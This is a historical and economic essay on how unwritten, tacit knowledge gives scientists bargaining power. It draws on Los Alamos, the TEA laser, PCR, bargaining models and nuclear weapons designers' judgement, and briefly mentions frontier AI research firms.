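# Tacit knowledge and the bargaining power of scientists, from nuclear weapons to frontier AI

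## Tacit knowledge and the first atomic bombs

Between 1943 and 1945 the United States designed and built the first atomic bombs at Los Alamos, a secret Manhattan Project laboratory in New Mexico. When the war ended in August 1945, the government owned the weapon, but only a few groups of scientists and engineers knew how to build a bomb and assemble one for use. They had learned much of this by doing the work, and it was not written down, so for the moment the government needed their help to make more bombs.

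A common view is that scientists in this position lose bargaining power as a programme matures. Bargaining power here means the ability to obtain pay, autonomy or a say in decisions because refusing or leaving would harm the employer. On this view, the pioneers have this power at first because nobody else can do what they do. Then colleagues write the methods down, engineers build them into machines and computer programs, students learn them, or a new technique makes them unnecessary, and the employer can do without the pioneers. The history of the bomb is relevant to AI today because the companies that build the most capable systems also depend on researchers whose skill is partly unwritten.

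The claim conflates whether anyone has put the knowledge into a form that others can use with whether the employer can replace the person who holds it. A laboratory can replace an expert by training an apprentice, even if nobody writes the knowledge down. It may also have extensive manuals and still depend on the one engineer who knows which parts of them are reliable.

### Tacit and explicit knowledge

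The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who summed it up in the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis 2013) starts from this remark. A chapter of *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996), written with Graham Spinardi, defines explicit knowledge as information or instructions that people can put into words or symbols, and so can store, copy and pass on in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has completely formulated, and perhaps nobody can, so people pass it on mainly through practice and personal contact. Most people who ride a bicycle, for example, could not explain how they do it, and they teach their children by holding the saddle rather than giving them written instructions. Codification turns tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge, such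 as a manual, a specification or a program.

The "perhaps" in that definition matters a good deal for bargaining. Some tacit knowledge is unwritten only because nobody has noticed that it is important. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes Iranian technicians who assembled centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, with their bare hands. Tiny traces of sweat and skin unbalanced the machines, and a significant number of them destroyed themselves. The engineers had plenty of information about centrifuges but did not know why these were failing. They found the cause by trial and error, which probably took some weeks, and solved the problem by using fabric gloves.

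Other knowledge is much harder to write down. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) gives school algebra as an example. A teacher can explain in a week how to move a term across an equation, but Collins points out that the pupil must also know when two x's stand for the same thing and when they do not, and that any list of rules for this soon becomes a list of every use anyone has ever made of the letter. An employer can write down the lesson about gloves in one sentence, but to get a second person with a feel for symbols, it has to train one.

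### The laser that nobody could build from print

Collins looked for this sort of knowledge in laboratories working on the TEA laser, a gas laser that runs at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had first operated one in 1968 and announced it in 1970, after two years of classification. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and he later interviewed scientists at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. Anyone who had built the simpler version of the laser before could build another in a few days.

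Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a group with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Scientists also told him of two attempts to learn from someone who knew all the particulars but had never built a laser, and both failed.

Builders could not tell which features mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalled that people who worked from the circuit diagram naturally stood the large, heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the lead to the top electrode too long, so its inductance (its opposition to rapid changes in current) was too high and the laser would not fire. People who had visited a working laboratory copied the metal frame they had seen there, which held the capacitor close to the electrode. Those who already had a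 laser often could not tell which features mattered either. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly. A group that tried to follow this advice could not overcome the difficulties. Another British group filed the electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

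Some scientists withheld information deliberately. Laboratories that saw themselves as competitors answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, and one scientist told Collins that he always told the truth, "but not the whole truth". Knowledge that someone could write down but chooses not to is a secret, though it looks the same as tacit knowledge to an outsider whose laser doesn't work. Secrets are a less secure source of bargaining power, because one indiscreet colleague can reveal them. Collins allowed that a laboratory might some day build the laser from written sources alone, and he thought the field was unusually well suited to his argument because it was new and experimental. A study of a dozen laboratories and one device cannot show how much of science works this way, but Collins (2001) later described a similar case, in which Western physicists took about 20 years to repeat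 Russian measurements on sapphire, partly because they lacked tacit knowledge.

Even while he was writing in 1974, the laser was becoming easier to acquire. A new journal article gave scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers, along with instructions for making a special machining tool. One American university group that set out to build the laser from the article first telephoned its authors to check the tolerances. Two Canadian firms had started to manufacture the laser, and one British laboratory bought a laser after failing to build its own.

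Biologists went through the same change with the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a technique used in DNA fingerprinting and much other research. At first, Dennis writes, each laboratory had one technician with "golden hands" who could make the reaction work. Manufacturers then built the procedure into a standard machine, which laboratories now buy and train their staff to use. Particle accelerators changed in a similar way. In the 1930s, groups that wanted a cyclotron, an early type of accelerator, often had to hire a student of its inventor, Ernest Lawrence, even though his group at Berkeley had published many papers. Industrial firms can now order a sophisticated accelerator from a supplier. What counts as tacit knowledge therefore changes over time. PCR is good evidence that a skill can pass into equipment, but Dennis doesn't describe the later careers of the people with golden hands,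 so the case doesn't show what they lost.

### Polanyi's case against state direction

Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge had a political purpose. Dennis traces it to Polanyi's fear that Nazi Germany and Stalinist Russia had endangered the freedom of science, and to his alarm that British scientists were beginning to favour planned research. The crystallographer J. D. Bernal had called for the state to plan research in *The Social Function of Science* (1939), and in 1940 Polanyi and others formed the Society for Freedom in Science to oppose such schemes. Tacit knowledge gave them an argument against planning. If research depends on knowledge too personal for the state ever to possess, then only people who have done successful research can understand and manage it, and politicians and officials should leave science to govern itself.

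This is in effect a claim about bargaining power, and it has two weak points. It assumes that the knowledge stays personal, but knowledge of PCR did not. It also assumes that a state must possess knowledge in order to direct it, and the Manhattan Project suggests otherwise. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the project, could not have done the physicists' work, but he could employ physicists and give them a goal, a budget and a secured site. Scientists managed the laboratory at Los Alamos, as Polanyi would have wished, but the government decided its purpose.

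### How the bombs worked

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei by neutrons. It needs fissile material, in practice uranium-235 or plutonium-239, in which each split nucleus releases neutrons that can split others. In a small enough piece, too many neutrons escape and the chain reaction dies out. A bomb must turn one or more of these subcritical pieces into a supercritical mass, in which the reaction grows, and must do so before the material blows itself apart.

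MacKenzie describes two ways of doing this. In the gun design, which the United States used at Hiroshima, a propellant charge shoots one piece of fissile material into another. In the implosion design, used at Nagasaki and in most later atomic bombs, a shell of chemical explosive squeezes a core until it is dense enough to become supercritical. In hydrogen bombs, whose modern form dates from 1951, an atomic bomb called the primary compresses and heats a secondary, in which light nuclei fuse and release far more energy.

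In a full nuclear test, a laboratory explodes a complete device. Physicists can learn a good deal by imploding a core of inert metal, but only a nuclear explosion shows whether the whole weapon works, and tests became the final check on designers' calculations and judgement. The first full test, on 16 July 1945 at the Trinity site in New Mexico, tested the implosion design. Nobody ran a full test of the gun bomb before Hiroshima. According to Dennis, the United States could not have produced enough uranium-235 for a second gun bomb before January 1946.

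### The laboratory that outgrew its plan

In April 1943, before the work at Los Alamos began, the theoretical physicist Robert Serber gave the first recruits there five lectures in which, as MacKenzie notes, the idea of the bomb was essentially complete. The physicists still had many measurements to make, but they were already confident enough to predict an explosion at least a thousand times as powerful as a chemical one. If explicit knowledge were enough to make a weapon, the remaining work should have been routine once the factories had delivered the fissile material.

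Many of the people involved expected just that. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised his friend Edward Teller not to bother joining the laboratory, because he thought the bomb would be easy to make once there was enough plutonium. In May 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed Los Alamos, thought that "three experienced men" and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. That autumn the experimental physicist John Manley drew up the first plan for the laboratory. It had room for six theorists with six assistants, twelve experimentalists with fourteen assistants, and five secretaries, 43 people in all. Oppenheimer enlarged it only slightly at first. An anniversary article from Los Alamos, *Here's your damned organization chart*, gives a higher figure for the original plan, about 100 physicists, and says the laboratory had outgrown it by May 1943. Less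 than three years after Manley's plan, the technical staff numbered about 3,000.

The physicists had to design most of the gun themselves, though it had looked like the simple part and they had expected to get one from the military. No army or navy gun was fast enough while also being small and light enough to drop from an aircraft. Using plutonium in a gun was a bigger problem. In the spring of 1944, measurements showed that plutonium from the reactors, unlike the tiny early samples from cyclotrons, contained an isotope that emitted neutrons at a much higher rate than expected. A plutonium gun would probably have gone off too early and fizzled. The laboratory abandoned it in July, and colleagues had to talk Oppenheimer out of resigning.

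That left implosion, a problem in the flow of matter under shock, which most of the nuclear physicists knew little about. Their early work was too formal and mathematical. Geoffrey Taylor, a British visitor with long experience in hydrodynamics, helped them because he had an intuitive grasp of how the material would behave. Chemists and metallurgists had to learn how to shape plutonium, a metal first produced only a few years earlier. Others had to mould high explosive without cracks or bubbles, more precisely than any earlier use had required, and then detonate it at every point at virtually the same moment. The laboratory also hired biologists, including an entomologist, to handle very small samples.

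The jump from 43 to 3,000 is only a rough measure of tacit knowledge. Some of it came from a decision to purify plutonium at Los Alamos instead of beside the reactors in Washington State, and some tasks needed many people more than rare skill. For example, a group of women, many of them scientists' wives, spent weeks doing the arithmetic for implosion on mechanical calculators. But the planners knew the physics and still failed to foresee most of the work, which is at least what one would expect if much of the necessary knowledge did not yet exist in any form.

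Dennis points out that the builders of the first bomb had no tacit knowledge of bomb-making when they started and acquired it on the job. They did have a great deal of experience from neighbouring fields and from their hobbies. Many American physicists of the time had been radio amateurs, and already knew how to solder, read a circuit diagram and diagnose a faulty vacuum tube. In 1945 the government therefore depended on laboratory skills that predated the project, plus about two years of bomb-making experience. Outsiders with similar training might also learn bomb-making, given time and material.

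The physical principles were no longer secret. In 1945 the government published a history of the project, the Smyth Report. It explained in general terms how a gun bomb works and how fissile material is produced, but it left out implosion. By 1946 a high-school physics teacher had reportedly used the report to calculate the size of an atomic bomb, though this brought him no closer to having one.

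The knowledge that still mattered was spread across many people. Colleagues called the plutonium weapon the "Christy gadget", after Robert Christy, who had proposed its solid core. But the laboratory had divided the work into narrow tasks, and MacKenzie regards both designs as products of a complex organisation rather than of individuals. Taber (2013), reviewing a later book by Collins, reports a similar but more general argument that an important form of tacit knowledge resides in groups and not in any one member. A metallurgist who could cast plutonium did not necessarily know how to time a detonator, and probably few people at Los Alamos could have stopped the work by leaving on their own. The loss of a whole group would have been more serious, and soon after Hiroshima some of the scientists began returning to their universities.

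## How being hard to replace gives a scientist bargaining power

When a physicist left Los Alamos for a university in the autumn of 1945, the laboratory lost that physicist's work until somebody else could do it. The size of the loss depended on the value of the work and on how long it took to replace the physicist, called the replacement time. Economists who model bargaining compare this kind of loss with what the employee could get elsewhere, and derive a simple formula for pay.

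### Pay and replacement time

Let L be the employer's loss if a scientist leaves: the value lost each month multiplied by the number of months it takes to replace them. The employer would pay up to L to keep the scientist. Let a be the scientist's outside option, the value to them of the best alternative, and so the least they would accept. If L is greater than a, both sides gain from a deal, and they have L − a to divide between them. A scientist who secures a share b of this gain gets

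p = a + b(L − a)

where p is pay or its equivalent in autonomy, since some scientists would take part of it as freedom to choose their own problems.

Suppose an employer loses 1 unit of value for each month it goes without a scientist, the scientist's outside option is worth 4, and the two sides split the gain equally, so b is 1/2. If the employer needs 60 months to find and train a successor, L is 60 and pay is 4 + ½(60 − 4) = 32. If it needs 12 months, pay is 4 + ½(12 − 4) = 8. The scientist does the same work equally well in both cases, so the difference in pay comes entirely from the replacement time. If replacement takes 4 months, pay equals the outside option, and if it takes less, the employer would let the scientist go.

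The equal split is an assumption, but a draft paper on pay inside firms, Stole and Zwiebel (1993), *Organizational Design and Technology Choice with Nonbinding Contracts*, offers an argument for it. If the two sides take turns making offers, and each refusal carries a small risk of ending the talks for good and leaving both with their outside options, each side gets about half of the gain. A scientist with debts, or an employer with a deadline, would probably get less.

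Pay can be high even when the replacement time is short. If the employer can replace the scientist in 12 months but loses 5 a month in the meantime, L is 60 again and pay is back at 32. A better outside option also raises pay. If L is 12 and a rival's offer raises a from 4 to 8, pay rises from 8 to 10. So scientists can become much easier to replace and still earn more than before, if their work has become more valuable or more employers want it.

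### Four routes to replaceability

An employer can shorten the time it takes to replace a scientist by having somebody write the knowledge down. The 1974 article on the TEA laser, for example, included drawings and part numbers. The employer can also build the knowledge into equipment, as manufacturers did with PCR, or have experts teach more people. Every student who left Ernest Lawrence's group able to build a cyclotron was one more person a university could hire. Or the employer can change the product so that making it no longer requires the skill. The American group that made its laser electrodes from banister rail didn't need a machinist who could cut an exact curve.

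People codify knowledge by writing it down or building it into tools. Teaching leaves it tacit but spreads it to more people, and a design change can make a skill worthless before anyone else has learned it. Soldiers later took over bomb assembly from scientists through more than one of these processes.

A historian cannot measure scientists' bargaining power by counting manuals, because manuals do not always make scientists quicker to replace. If finding a new expert used to take three years, and a newcomer now needs three years to understand the laboratory's reports, the reports have not shortened the replacement time.

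Teaching also differs from the other routes in its effect on the people who remain. Six apprentices who have learned the skill might resign, possibly on the same day, which is not a risk with a machine.

### Ten specialists and one project

Suppose a project is worth 100 to the employer if at least 8 of its 10 specialists stay, and nothing otherwise. If one or two leave, the rest can finish the work and the employer loses no output, but if three leave, the employer loses the full 100.

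A single specialist who threatens to leave therefore seems to have no bargaining power, since L is zero. But any three who threaten to leave together put the whole 100 at risk. If their outside options are worth nothing and they split the gain equally with the employer, the formula gives the three 50 in total. This is collective leverage, the power that members of a group have together even when the employer could do without any one of them.

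A joint threat to leave is fragile when only three specialists make it. Suppose the project can survive losing two specialists. The employer then has to persuade only one of the three to stay, but if six threaten to leave, it has to persuade four. The specialists also have to find one another and agree on a demand, which is harder in a laboratory that divides its work into narrow tasks and discourages people from discussing it.

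### Why an employer hires people it does not need

The ten specialists have some individual power, however, if each of them can renegotiate their pay. Stole and Zwiebel (1996), in *Intra-firm Bargaining under Non-binding Contracts*, analysed a firm whose contracts are not binding, so until production starts, any employee can ask for new terms or quit, and the firm can dismiss anyone. In the 1993 draft, the firm cannot hire outsiders at this stage because they would need time to train. If an employee quits, the firm therefore loses that person's output and has a weaker bargaining position with the remaining employees.

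A firm can protect itself by hiring another employee, as an example in the draft shows. One employee produces 6, two produce 7 between them, and each could earn 2 elsewhere. If the firm could hire at the market wage of 2, it would take on one person and keep 4. If that person can bargain, the wage is 2 + ½(6 − 2) = 4, and the firm keeps only 2. With a second employee, the firm loses only 1 in output if either quits, though it must also raise the other's wage to 4. When both sides take this into account, the wages come down to about 2.33 each, and the firm keeps about 2.33 as well. The second hire is wasteful, because that person adds 1 to output and could have earned 2 elsewhere, but it raises the firm's profit by weakening the first employee's bargaining position. In general, Stole and Zwiebel find that such a firm keeps hiring until wages fall almost to what its employees could earn elsewhere.

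Their formula also applies to the project that needs eight specialists. If the specialists have no outside wage, the 100 divides as follows.

| Specialists hired | Employer keeps | Each specialist gets |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| 9 | 20.0 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 27.3 | 7.3 |
| 12 | 38.5 | 5.1 |

With exactly eight, every specialist can stop the project, and together they take 89 of the 100. Each specialist beyond the eighth adds no output but shifts some of the money to the employer. Even with ten, each specialist gets 7.3 for staying. If one of them left, output would not change, but the nine who remained would each ask for 8.9, and the employer's profit would drop from 27.3 to 20.

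In the model, a union can lower the specialists' pay. If the ten bargained as one body, they would get 50 in total and the employer would get 50, whereas the ten get a total of 73 by bargaining separately. Stole and Zwiebel show that a union helps employees when each extra person adds less to output than the one before, and hurts them when each adds more, as in a project that needs a minimum number of people. The result depends on everyone foreseeing a chain of departures and renegotiations, and probably few scientists think about their salaries this way. Still, acting together does not guarantee higher pay. It matters more for stopping a project or changing its purpose, because three specialists who object to the work can halt it together, while one cannot.

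These incentives also affect which methods an employer chooses. Suppose that 100 employees with no outside wage can produce the same total output in two ways. The firm in this model keeps two thirds of the output if each recruit adds less than the one before, but only one third if each adds more. It may therefore choose a less productive method because it depends less on the last few people. When a laboratory buys an expensive machine to replace a skill, the purchase alone doesn't show whether the laboratory is improving its work or its bargaining position.

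Training costs limit how many spare staff an employer hires. In the model, the firm and the employee each bear half of the cost, and the firm hires as though the outside wage had risen by the full amount. A spare clerk costs little to keep, but a spare physicist who needs five years of training costs much more, so the scientists who are hardest to replace are also the most expensive to duplicate. *Organizational Design and Technology Choice under Intrafirm Bargaining* (Stole and Zwiebel, 1996) also applies the model to cross-training, in which employees learn one another's jobs.

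### When people write knowledge down

If codification weakens experts, employers might want to codify everything and experts might refuse. The economists Cowan, David and Foray, in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000), were sceptical of tacit knowledge and asked what makes people record what they know. They wrote that the choice depends on "the perceived costs and benefits" (quoted in Kimble, *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*). They set aside knowledge that nobody could ever put into words and focused on the much larger amount that people could write down but have not.

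Their analysis depends on what they call a codebook, an agreed dictionary that lets a reader interpret a document. According to Kimble, where no codebook exists, people must first develop concepts and a vocabulary, which is especially expensive when they disagree. Then they must write the codebook and keep it consistent as they add new material, which is most expensive in a new activity because its terms have not yet settled. On this account, codification is most expensive at the start of a field, when the pioneers are also hardest to replace.

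A codebook can also exist without anyone seeming to use it. Cowan and colleagues describe researchers who know their written sources so well that they open them only to settle disputes. A visitor would think their knowledge was tacit, and their employer might too. An employer that makes this mistake will overestimate how long it would take to replace them and pay them more than it needs to.

The bargaining formula shows that the two sides do not share costs and benefits equally, which a single sum leaves out. For the scientist with a replacement time of 60 months, a manual that cut this to 12 would reduce pay from 32 to 8. If the scientist stays, the manual transfers 24 to the employer without creating any value. It creates value for the two of them together only if the scientist might leave anyway, because it would save the employer 48 if the scientist left. The employer could offer the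 scientist 24 as compensation for writing the manual, but it would gain nothing unless it expected to need the manual. It could order the scientist to write one, but only the scientist would know whether anything was missing.

The sociologist Michel Crozier found workers who behaved as though they had done this calculation. In *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964), he described French state tobacco factories where rules governed almost everything except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, and they kept production workers away from repairs, explained nothing, and relied on settings only they knew. Drawings and repair instructions disappeared from the factories. Supervisors depended on the maintenance workers but could not check their work. Much of the know-how could have been written in a manual, so it was as much a secret as a skill, and the maintenance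 workers' power lasted only as long as they all kept it to themselves.

In *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power*, Hickson, Hinings and colleagues (1971) proposed a general theory of such cases, in which power inside an organisation comes from the way it divides its labour. A department has more power if it copes well with uncertainties that trouble the others, if its work is central, and if its staff are hard to replace. They also argued that a department that turns its methods into set procedures makes it easier for others to take over its work. The evidence for the theory is modest. In *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, Saunders (1990) collected questionnaires and interviews from 54 administrators at five universities and found partial support for a modified version. University administration is quite different from weapons physics, and the theory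 concerns departments, so it is more useful for explaining collective leverage than the leverage of any one scientist.

Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002), in *Why all this Fuss about Codified and Tacit Knowledge?*, criticised Cowan, David and Foray for overlooking the difference between knowing facts and having a skill. They argued that people can rarely codify a body of knowledge completely without losing some of it, and they rejected the idea that codification is always progress. Kimble gives the example of Xerox. In its early attempts to manage knowledge, the company recorded how it thought employees should do their work but ignored what they had learned in practice, which later turned out to be vital.

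In the formula, this criticism concerns how much a manual reduces the replacement time. If the manual contains only the facts and a successor must still acquire the skill, the replacement time might fall from 60 months to 40 instead of 12, and pay would fall only to 22. Cowan and colleagues explain well when people will try to codify knowledge, but they don't show that the attempt will work. The failures of Collins's laser builders support Johnson and colleagues on this point. However, Steinmueller (2022), in *Economics of knowledge codification*, notes that codification technologies improve, so knowledge that was once too expensive to record may later become cheap to record.

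### Star scientists and sudden deaths

Biotechnology offers some evidence on scientists whose knowledge was scarce. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues published a way to join pieces of DNA and copy them in bacteria, the discovery that founded the industry. *Intellectual Capital and the Birth of U.S. Biotechnology Enterprises* (Zucker, Darby and Brewer, 1994) compares where and when American biotechnology firms started between 1976 and 1989 with the local number of highly productive "star" scientists, the presence of strong university programmes and venture capital, and other economic conditions.

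The number of star scientists nearby best predicted where and when firms appeared. Good universities had a separate effect, but after Zucker and colleagues controlled for the scientists, areas with more venture capital firms were less likely to see new biotechnology firms. They concluded that, at least early on, the stars were the scarce resource and could not easily be moved. They explained this by "natural excludability," meaning that outsiders could not readily use the knowledge without the people who held it, so the scientists could earn unusually high returns from it.

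*Star scientists and institutional transformation* (Zucker and Darby, 1996) estimates that the stars' knowledge had extraordinary scientific and financial value for only some 10 to 15 years after the 1973 discovery. This is consistent with other people gradually learning the techniques, but the dates alone cannot show whether the cause was teaching, manuals or better equipment. The study of foundings is also indirect evidence about pay, because it counts firms, not salaries. A scientist who can start a company has an excellent outside option, so some of the stars' power may have come from that option (a large *a*) rather than from a long replacement time.

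Economists who want direct evidence on replacement need employees who leave for reasons unrelated to pay. Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, used unexpected deaths. They used German social security records to identify about 34,000 firms with fewer than 30 employees in which a worker had died, and compared them with similar firms where nobody had died that year. They excluded workers who had been in hospital or had a long illness in the five years before they died, since the employer might have expected the death. Before the deaths, pay in the two groups of firms had followed parallel trends.

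The surviving colleagues earned about 0.6 per cent more in the year after a death and were more likely to stay. If the firms could have replaced the dead workers immediately, the deaths would not have affected anyone else's pay. Over five years, the extra earnings of all the surviving colleagues in a firm came to about €4,241, or 13 per cent of the average deceased worker's annual earnings. Colleagues in the same occupation received most of the increase. When a manager or a highly skilled worker died, people in other occupations earned less, presumably because their work was worth less without the specialist.

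Jäger and colleagues fitted a model of wage-setting to these results to estimate the cost of replacing a worker. Depending on the assumptions, the cost came to between 65 and 278 per cent of a year's salary, or roughly 8 to 33 months' pay. Earlier estimates from surveys of what firms spend on hiring and training were nearer one month's pay. The cost was higher where few local workers had the same occupation. They also found that a bargaining model of Stole and Zwiebel's kind gave similar predictions.

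This is strong evidence that ordinary employers cannot replace people freely, and that the employees who remain gain from a colleague's absence. It is weaker evidence about leading scientists, because the firms were small and the records do not show earnings above a ceiling, which was €66,000 in western Germany in 2011. The study also measures what the remaining employees gained, not what the worker who died might have obtained by threatening to leave, which nobody can observe.

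### A stock of unrecorded know-how

The bargaining formula describes one moment. Whether pioneers lose power over time depends partly on how fast new know-how appears compared with how fast people record it. A small model illustrates this, with invented numbers. Let K be the stock of know-how that a project needs and nobody has recorded. New work adds g items a year, and people record a proportion of the stock at a rate c:

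dK/dt = g − cK

The stock stops changing when people record know-how as fast as new work creates it, which happens when K equals g/c. If g is 10 items a year and c is 0.5, an item waits two years on average before somebody records it, and the stock settles at 20. If c rises to 2, the average wait falls to six months and the stock settles at 5. But if g also quadruples, the stock settles at 20 again, so faster recording reduces an employer's dependence only if c grows by a larger factor than g.

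If new work stops and c is 0.5, half of the stock is gone in 1.4 years and three quarters in 2.8. So a mature project could stop depending on its pioneers quite quickly because it had stopped discovering things, even if nobody improved its record-keeping.

In the model, every item is equally easy to record. In a real laboratory, people would write down the easy items first, so the stock would increasingly consist of skills that are hard to describe. The model also leaves out who holds the know-how. Teaching a second person everything the first knows leaves K unchanged, though it may cut the replacement time from years to days. K would also fall if an expert persuaded the employer to drop a difficult method, even though nobody had recorded anything.

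The bargaining formula also makes assumptions that may not hold. It assumes that both sides know L, but an employer may learn how much it needed a scientist only after they have left. It assumes that the scientist could really leave, which secrecy rules, a contract, patriotism or family might prevent. It also treats money and influence as interchangeable, so that an employer who owes a scientist 32 can provide it in either form. But a government might double a physicist's salary and refuse them any say in how it uses the bomb.

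## What bomb designers knew that was not written down

How quickly a government can replace a bomb designer depends partly on what the designer knows that a successor cannot look up. For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories between 1989 and 1991 to find out what that knowledge was. Most came from Los Alamos or Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, which opened in California in 1952. Some were computing specialists, and others were weapons designers, who are responsible for a weapon's physics design and judge whether changes to it matter. The sociologists had no security clearance, so they asked how designers worked and avoided the details of any particular weapon.

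MacKenzie and Spinardi compared these interviews with the wartime history of Los Alamos and with the records of other countries' bomb programmes, and concluded that designers everywhere had relied on tacit knowledge. If all design and production stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, that knowledge might die with the people who held it. A country that wanted nuclear weapons again would have to reinvent them, even if it had kept the drawings. They wrote that in this "important (though qualified) sense" the weapons would have been uninvented. If they are right, a government that owns every document in a weapons laboratory still depends on the people who work there.

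### Why the computer programs were not enough

By the late 1980s, bomb design looked thoroughly codified. Designers used computer programs, called codes, to calculate how a nuclear weapon would behave. A typical American code had between 100,000 and a million lines. Most of the physics in it was well established, and some laboratory staff found the work routine or even dull.

Designers could not calculate an explosion from basic physics alone. Physicists had good equations for many of the separate processes, but in a bomb these processes affect one another, and nobody could solve the combined equations by hand. Computers helped a great deal, but the programs, known as codes, were still incomplete. One designer told MacKenzie and Spinardi that nobody could even write down all the relevant equations, and that the latest codes still left out "major pieces of physics". Another thought that the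 codes explained 95 per cent of what happened at best, and sometimes only half. Programmers had to fill the gaps with approximations, and they needed experience to choose good ones.

Designers trusted the codes least for the primary, the atomic bomb that sets off a hydrogen bomb. The primary starts as cold metal at low pressure and passes through a wide range of conditions as it explodes. The secondary works entirely at high temperature and pressure, where the behaviour of materials is simpler to calculate.

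Boosting was the hardest part to predict. To get more energy from a primary, designers inject a gas of fusion fuel as the bomb begins to explode. The gas fuses and releases neutrons, which split more of the heavy nuclei. One American designer credited boosting with most of a hundredfold improvement in the efficiency of fission weapons since 1945. But the fusion begins only when the fission explosion is already under way, so scientists cannot easily study it in a laboratory, and it then alters that explosion. If boosting is too weak, a small primary may fail to ignite the secondary, and the bomb then releases only a fraction of the intended energy. The armed forces wanted more energy from less weight, so designers had worked "near the cliff", where a small change in conditions could cause this failure.

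Designers checked a computer code against a nuclear test by predicting the yield, the energy of the explosion, and comparing it with the yield the laboratory measured. Staff used the measurements to set values in the code that they could not derive from theory, and they would not use a new code until it reproduced the results of earlier tests. Even after these adjustments, predictions almost never matched exactly, and designers regarded a prediction as "pretty good" if the actual yield fell within 25 per cent of it.

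A close match did not prove that the code was right either. The explosion destroys nearby instruments almost at once, and instruments inside the bomb would stop it from working. Designers therefore had to rely largely on totals such as the yield, which combine everything that happens in a very short time. Several different models could produce the same total, and a model that succeeded with one weapon might be badly wrong about the next. Interviewees said that nobody could explain some of the yields that fell far below prediction, or some of the predictions that were correct. Designers used between 10 and 30 per cent of American tests to investigate such questions instead of trying out a particular weapon.

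### What designers meant by judgement

When theory, codes and tests left designers uncertain, they relied on what they called "judgement". To decide how far to trust a new calculation, a designer had to know which parts of the code were reliable and which approximations might fail in a new design. The designer also had to allow for temperature, ageing and variations in manufacture. The United States could not test every combination of these, because tests were expensive and politically sensitive.

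One designer told MacKenzie and Spinardi that he had tried to write all this down in a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". He may have meant that new designs and test results appeared faster than he could record them. In that case the knowledge was only temporarily tacit, and an author could catch up once the laboratories stopped designing new weapons. Or he may have meant that the right decision depended so much on the particular case that no general account would help a reader. In that case stopping design work would make the book no easier to write, and the laboratory would still have to train successors in person.

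New designers learned by working beside senior ones, and the interviewees thought a newcomer needed at least five years to become useful. The country had only a few dozen good designers, so each would seem to have been slow to replace and to have had considerable bargaining power, but two features of the work reduced that power.

Colleagues might associate a weapon with its lead designer, but no design went into production until peers had reviewed it at length. Younger designers took their calculations to people who had seen many tests. A Livermore designer told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached the test schedule, and that he had seen men in tears over how theirs were received. Because of these reviews, several people understood any design that mattered, so the laboratory could probably continue work on a weapon if its lead designer left. The senior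 reviewers had much more leverage as a group. If they had all refused to approve a design, the laboratory's managers would have had nobody else in the building to tell them whether it would work.

The other was the lack of alternative employers. Designers' judgement was secret as well as tacit, and only a few governments had any use for it, lawful or not. A designer could leave for a university or a company, but would have to rely on other skills there. Designers could improve their judgement only by seeing the results of tests, which the government paid for and could stop.

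### A scratch on a part

Designers kept making decisions after the factories had received their drawings. A nuclear weapon has thousands of parts, and workers inevitably nick or scratch some of them. Most of the marks are harmless, but a few would affect the explosion. Discarding or fully testing every marked part would have cost far too much, so the factories sent a report on each one to the laboratory, where a designer decided whether the flaw mattered. In the late 1980s, Livermore's designers dealt with 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each weapon system.

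A specification describes a part without the scratch, so it could not settle the question. It also could not guarantee that two weapons of "the same design" were alike. A supplier might go out of business, a new safety rule might forbid a material, or an improved component might fail in an unexpected way. According to one account that MacKenzie and Spinardi quote, the documentation had never been exact enough to ensure replication, and individuals at the plants learned to fill the gaps. The plant workers had tacit skills too. For one warhead, engineers tried several instruments to tell when a metal surface was clean enough for bonding, and found none as good as the human eye.

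If everyone who understood a weapon system had stopped answering the flaw reports, marked parts would have piled up at the plant within days and disrupted production. One designer could not have done this, because a colleague could have taken over the reports. Even a joint refusal would have done limited damage, because the government could have scrapped the doubtful parts and paid for new ones until it found other people to judge them.

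### Copying the bomb

Another way to measure what a laboratory left out of its documents is to see how quickly outsiders could repeat the work using them. If the documents were sufficient, a competent group should have been much faster than the original team.

Livermore's staff, once cleared, could consult the diagrams and data from Los Alamos, but few of them had designed a nuclear weapon. The laboratory grew out of a group of about forty people at Berkeley, about twenty of them postdoctoral physicists. Its founder, Edward Teller, had spent much of the war on ideas for the hydrogen bomb rather than on the practical problems of the atomic bomb. He had also criticised Los Alamos, and the staff there resented it, so Livermore could get reports from Los Alamos more easily than close collaboration.

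Livermore's first two tests, on 31 March and 11 April 1953, failed. The first explosion was so feeble that it left the tower under the bomb standing. Livermore staff tried to pull the tower down with a jeep, but photographers from Los Alamos photographed it first. Livermore's first hydrogen bomb test, in April 1954, released less than a tenth of the expected energy. The laboratory had its first success in March 1955.

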